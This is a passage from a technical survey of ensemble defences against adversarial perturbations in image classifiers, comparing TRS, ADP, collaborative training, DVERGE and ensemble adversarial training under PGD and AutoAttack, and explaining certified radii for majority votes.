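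Most of the improvement seems to come from the smoothness penalty. At a perturbation size of 0.02 on CIFAR-10, the ensemble kept 13.8% accuracy with that penalty alone, 0.0% with the cosine penalty alone, and 15.1% with both. On MNIST at 0.15, the figures were 80.7%, 0.0% and 85.1%. The smoothness penalty would work just as well on one network, since it doesn't compare the members. It mainly makes each member harder to fool, and the orthogonal gradients from the cosine penalty then add a few points.

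Accuracy under PGD at 0.01 also fell from 50.5% to 15.7% when the penalty on gradient length applied only at the training image and not at the worst point nearby.

Smoothness can also increase transfer. *TRS* proves a lower bound on transfer as well, which rises as the networks become smoother. Two smooth networks with similar gradients must be fooled by many of the same perturbations, because their gradients still predict how the loss changes at some distance from the image. Consistent with this, Demontis and colleagues found that perturbations transferred better from smoother source networks. So smoothing the members without separating their gradients might raise both the transfer rate and the robust accuracy.

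### Lower transfer without a safer ensemble

*Improving Ensemble Robustness by Collaboratively Promoting and Demoting Adversarial Robustness* proposes collaborative training, which runs PGD on each member separately and trains that member to classify the resulting images correctly. Each member also trains on images altered to fool the other members. If it tends to classify such an image correctly, it trains to become more confident in the correct label. If it tends to be wrong, it trains to become unsure, so that its mistake has little influence on the ensemble's averaged probabilities.

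For member i and an image x_j altered to fool member j, let p be the probability that member i gives to the correct label. The added loss is

$$\lambda_1\, p\, L_i(x_j, y) \;-\; \lambda_2\,(1-p)\,H\big(f_i(x_j)\big)$$

where H is the entropy of member i's prediction. The weights p and 1 − p switch gradually between the two tasks.

The study compared two-member ensembles on CIFAR-10, using 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. The ADP ensemble here also had adversarial training:

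| Accuracy under PGD | ADP | Collaborative training |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1, attacked directly | 31.0% | 41.7% |
| Member 2, attacked directly | 33.1% | 41.4% |
| A member, when the attack targets the other one (average) | 61.7% | 58.4% |
| Ensemble, joint attack | 42.9% | 45.5% |

Under the joint attack, the members divided the images as follows:

| Members that are right | ADP | Collaborative training |
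|---|---|---|
| Both | 25.7% | 39.9% |
| Exactly one | 24.8% | 10.7% |
| Neither | 49.5% | 49.5% |

The ADP members were better protected from each other's perturbations, yet the ADP ensemble was less robust than the collaboratively trained one. Both ensembles had all their members fooled on the same share of images, about half. On the other half, the collaboratively trained members were usually both right, while often only one ADP member was right and had to outweigh the other for the ensemble to be correct. It did so on 17.2% of all images and failed to on 7.6%.

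The study's own measure makes the difference in transfer look larger. It subtracts each member's accuracy under direct attack from the other member's accuracy on the same images, then adds the two results, so a higher score means less transfer. ADP scores 59.3 points and collaborative training scores 33.7. About three-quarters of that gap comes from accuracy under direct attack, so an ensemble scores lower when its members are more robust to direct attack.

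The paper concludes that an ensemble can't be secure against an attacker with full access unless its members withstand direct attacks. The linear calculation supports this. If two members have orthogonal gradients and fooling either one takes a perturbation of size d, fooling both takes 1.41d, so the ensemble's threshold is tiny when d is tiny.

A smaller experiment by Yang and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained DVERGE ensembles that always matched the same hidden layer. Deep layers gave lower transfer between members, but shallow layers made each member somewhat more robust by itself and produced better ensembles. Under a joint attack at 0.01, accuracy was 39.3% and 36.5% for two shallow layers, compared with 31.0% and 33.5% for two deep ones.

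Collaborative training also has a detection mode, which trains members to be uncertain about each other's altered images, even when they classify those images correctly. An uncertain prediction is then treated as a sign of attack. With two ResNets, the detection mode raised accuracy on unaltered images from 84.5% to 91.0%. Even at an attack strength of 1/255, an altered image was rated more suspicious than an unaltered one about 93% of the time. But the test used only standard attacks designed to cause errors. It did not include attacks adapted to the detector, like those He and colleagues used to defeat earlier detectors.

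### Adversarial training of the whole ensemble

The simplest alternative treats the ensemble as one large network. At each training step, PGD attacks the averaged prediction, and all the members learn from the resulting images. With F for the ensemble's loss and θ for all its weights, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon} F_\theta(x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

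This method trains directly against the joint attack, without explicitly encouraging diversity. At a perturbation budget of 0.03, Yang and colleagues measured an accuracy of 48.2%, compared with 2.2% for DVERGE. However, its accuracy on unaltered images was lower, at 77.2% compared with 91.3%. DVERGE could well be the better choice at budgets below 0.01, where it still classifies many images correctly.

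Adding members barely improves the robustness of an adversarially trained ensemble. Accuracy at a perturbation strength of 0.03 was 48.2% with three members, 48.5% with five and 48.9% with eight. Combined with DVERGE, adversarial training gave lower accuracy, which fell from 44.1% with three members to 42.2% with five and 40.8% with eight. Each added member contributes another term to the DVERGE loss, which reduces the influence of adversarial training. Accuracy on unaltered images rose from 81.4% to 85.0% over the same range, so diversity mostly improved ordinary accuracy while reducing robustness to larger perturbations.

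TRS combined somewhat better with adversarial training. Among images that the ensemble classified correctly before the attack, adding TRS raised accuracy under PGD from 88.4% to 90.7% at an attack strength of 0.01, and from 76.1% to 76.6% at 0.02.

All these figures come from PGD, which can overstate robustness. *Improving Ensemble Robustness by Collaboratively Promoting and Demoting Adversarial Robustness* also ran AutoAttack on its ensembles. These are its results for standard convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and every method in the table includes adversarial training:

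| Method | Members | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1 | 38.0% | 25.1% |
| Whole ensemble | 2 | 39.7% | 25.0% |
| Whole ensemble | 3 | 40.8% | 25.5% |
| ADP | 2 | 42.2% | 24.4% |
| ADP | 3 | 43.9% | 28.1% |
| Collaborative training | 2 | 44.7% | 29.9% |
| Collaborative training | 3 | 46.8% | 31.9% |

Under PGD, every ensemble beats the single network. Under AutoAttack, neither training the whole ensemble as one network nor ADP with two members gives a clear advantage, while collaborative training keeps most of its lead. AutoAttack ran on 1,000 images, so differences of one or two points could be chance. Collaborative training is the only one of these methods that attacks each member separately during training, so each member trains on its own worst perturbations.

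The gap between accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack is even larger for ResNets. Three collaboratively trained ResNets kept 48.6% accuracy under PGD but 20.8% under AutoAttack, while a single adversarially trained ResNet kept 41.4% and 16.1%. This may be because the ResNets were trained on weaker attacks, with budgets drawn at random between 0.01 and 0.05 and steps of a tenth of the budget.

None of these ensembles is nearly as robust as a good single network. The CIFAR-10 network that Madry and colleagues trained adversarially kept 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, and researchers have trained more robust networks since. This suggests that a developer with more computing power should consider a larger adversarially trained network before adding small members. It doesn't show that a single network is better at equal size, because Madry and colleagues' network is many times larger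 than three ResNet-20s. Yang and colleagues note that adversarial training needs a much larger architecture to work well.

### What a certificate guarantees

Every accuracy in this section is an upper limit. An ensemble's accuracy of 15% or 26% under PGD at 0.02 could still fall to almost nothing under a better attack, as it did for most of the defences that Gao and colleagues attacked.

A certified radius r comes with a proof that no perturbation shorter than r changes the label a given network assigns to a given image. The proof covers single-member attacks, joint attacks and attacks that nobody has invented yet. A network's certified accuracy at ε, the share of test images it classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε, is therefore a lower limit on its robust accuracy. Its accuracy under the best known attack is an upper limit.

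The simplest certificate uses the margin. If a network's margin on an image is m, and moving the image a distance t lowers the margin by at most Lt, then no perturbation shorter than m/L can change the label. A good value of L is hard to find for a deep network. Bounds that are easy to compute are often much larger than the true rate, which makes the certified radius much too small.

Certified radii for the members also give a certified radius for their majority vote. Suppose five members classify an image correctly and have certified radii of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Against any perturbation shorter than 0.3, at least three members stay right, so the vote can't change. In general, when the number of members is odd, the vote's certified radius is the median of theirs. This certificate doesn't depend on transfer, because it already allows for one perturbation fooling every member whose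 radius it reaches or exceeds.

The middle radius is a cautious bound. In the 20-pixel ensemble, each member fails at 0.01, so the middle radius is 0.01, but no perturbation below 0.0133 can change the vote. This threshold is a third larger because the members' weights disagree. To certify the larger radius, the proof has to consider the members together and show that no allowed perturbation fools two of them at once.
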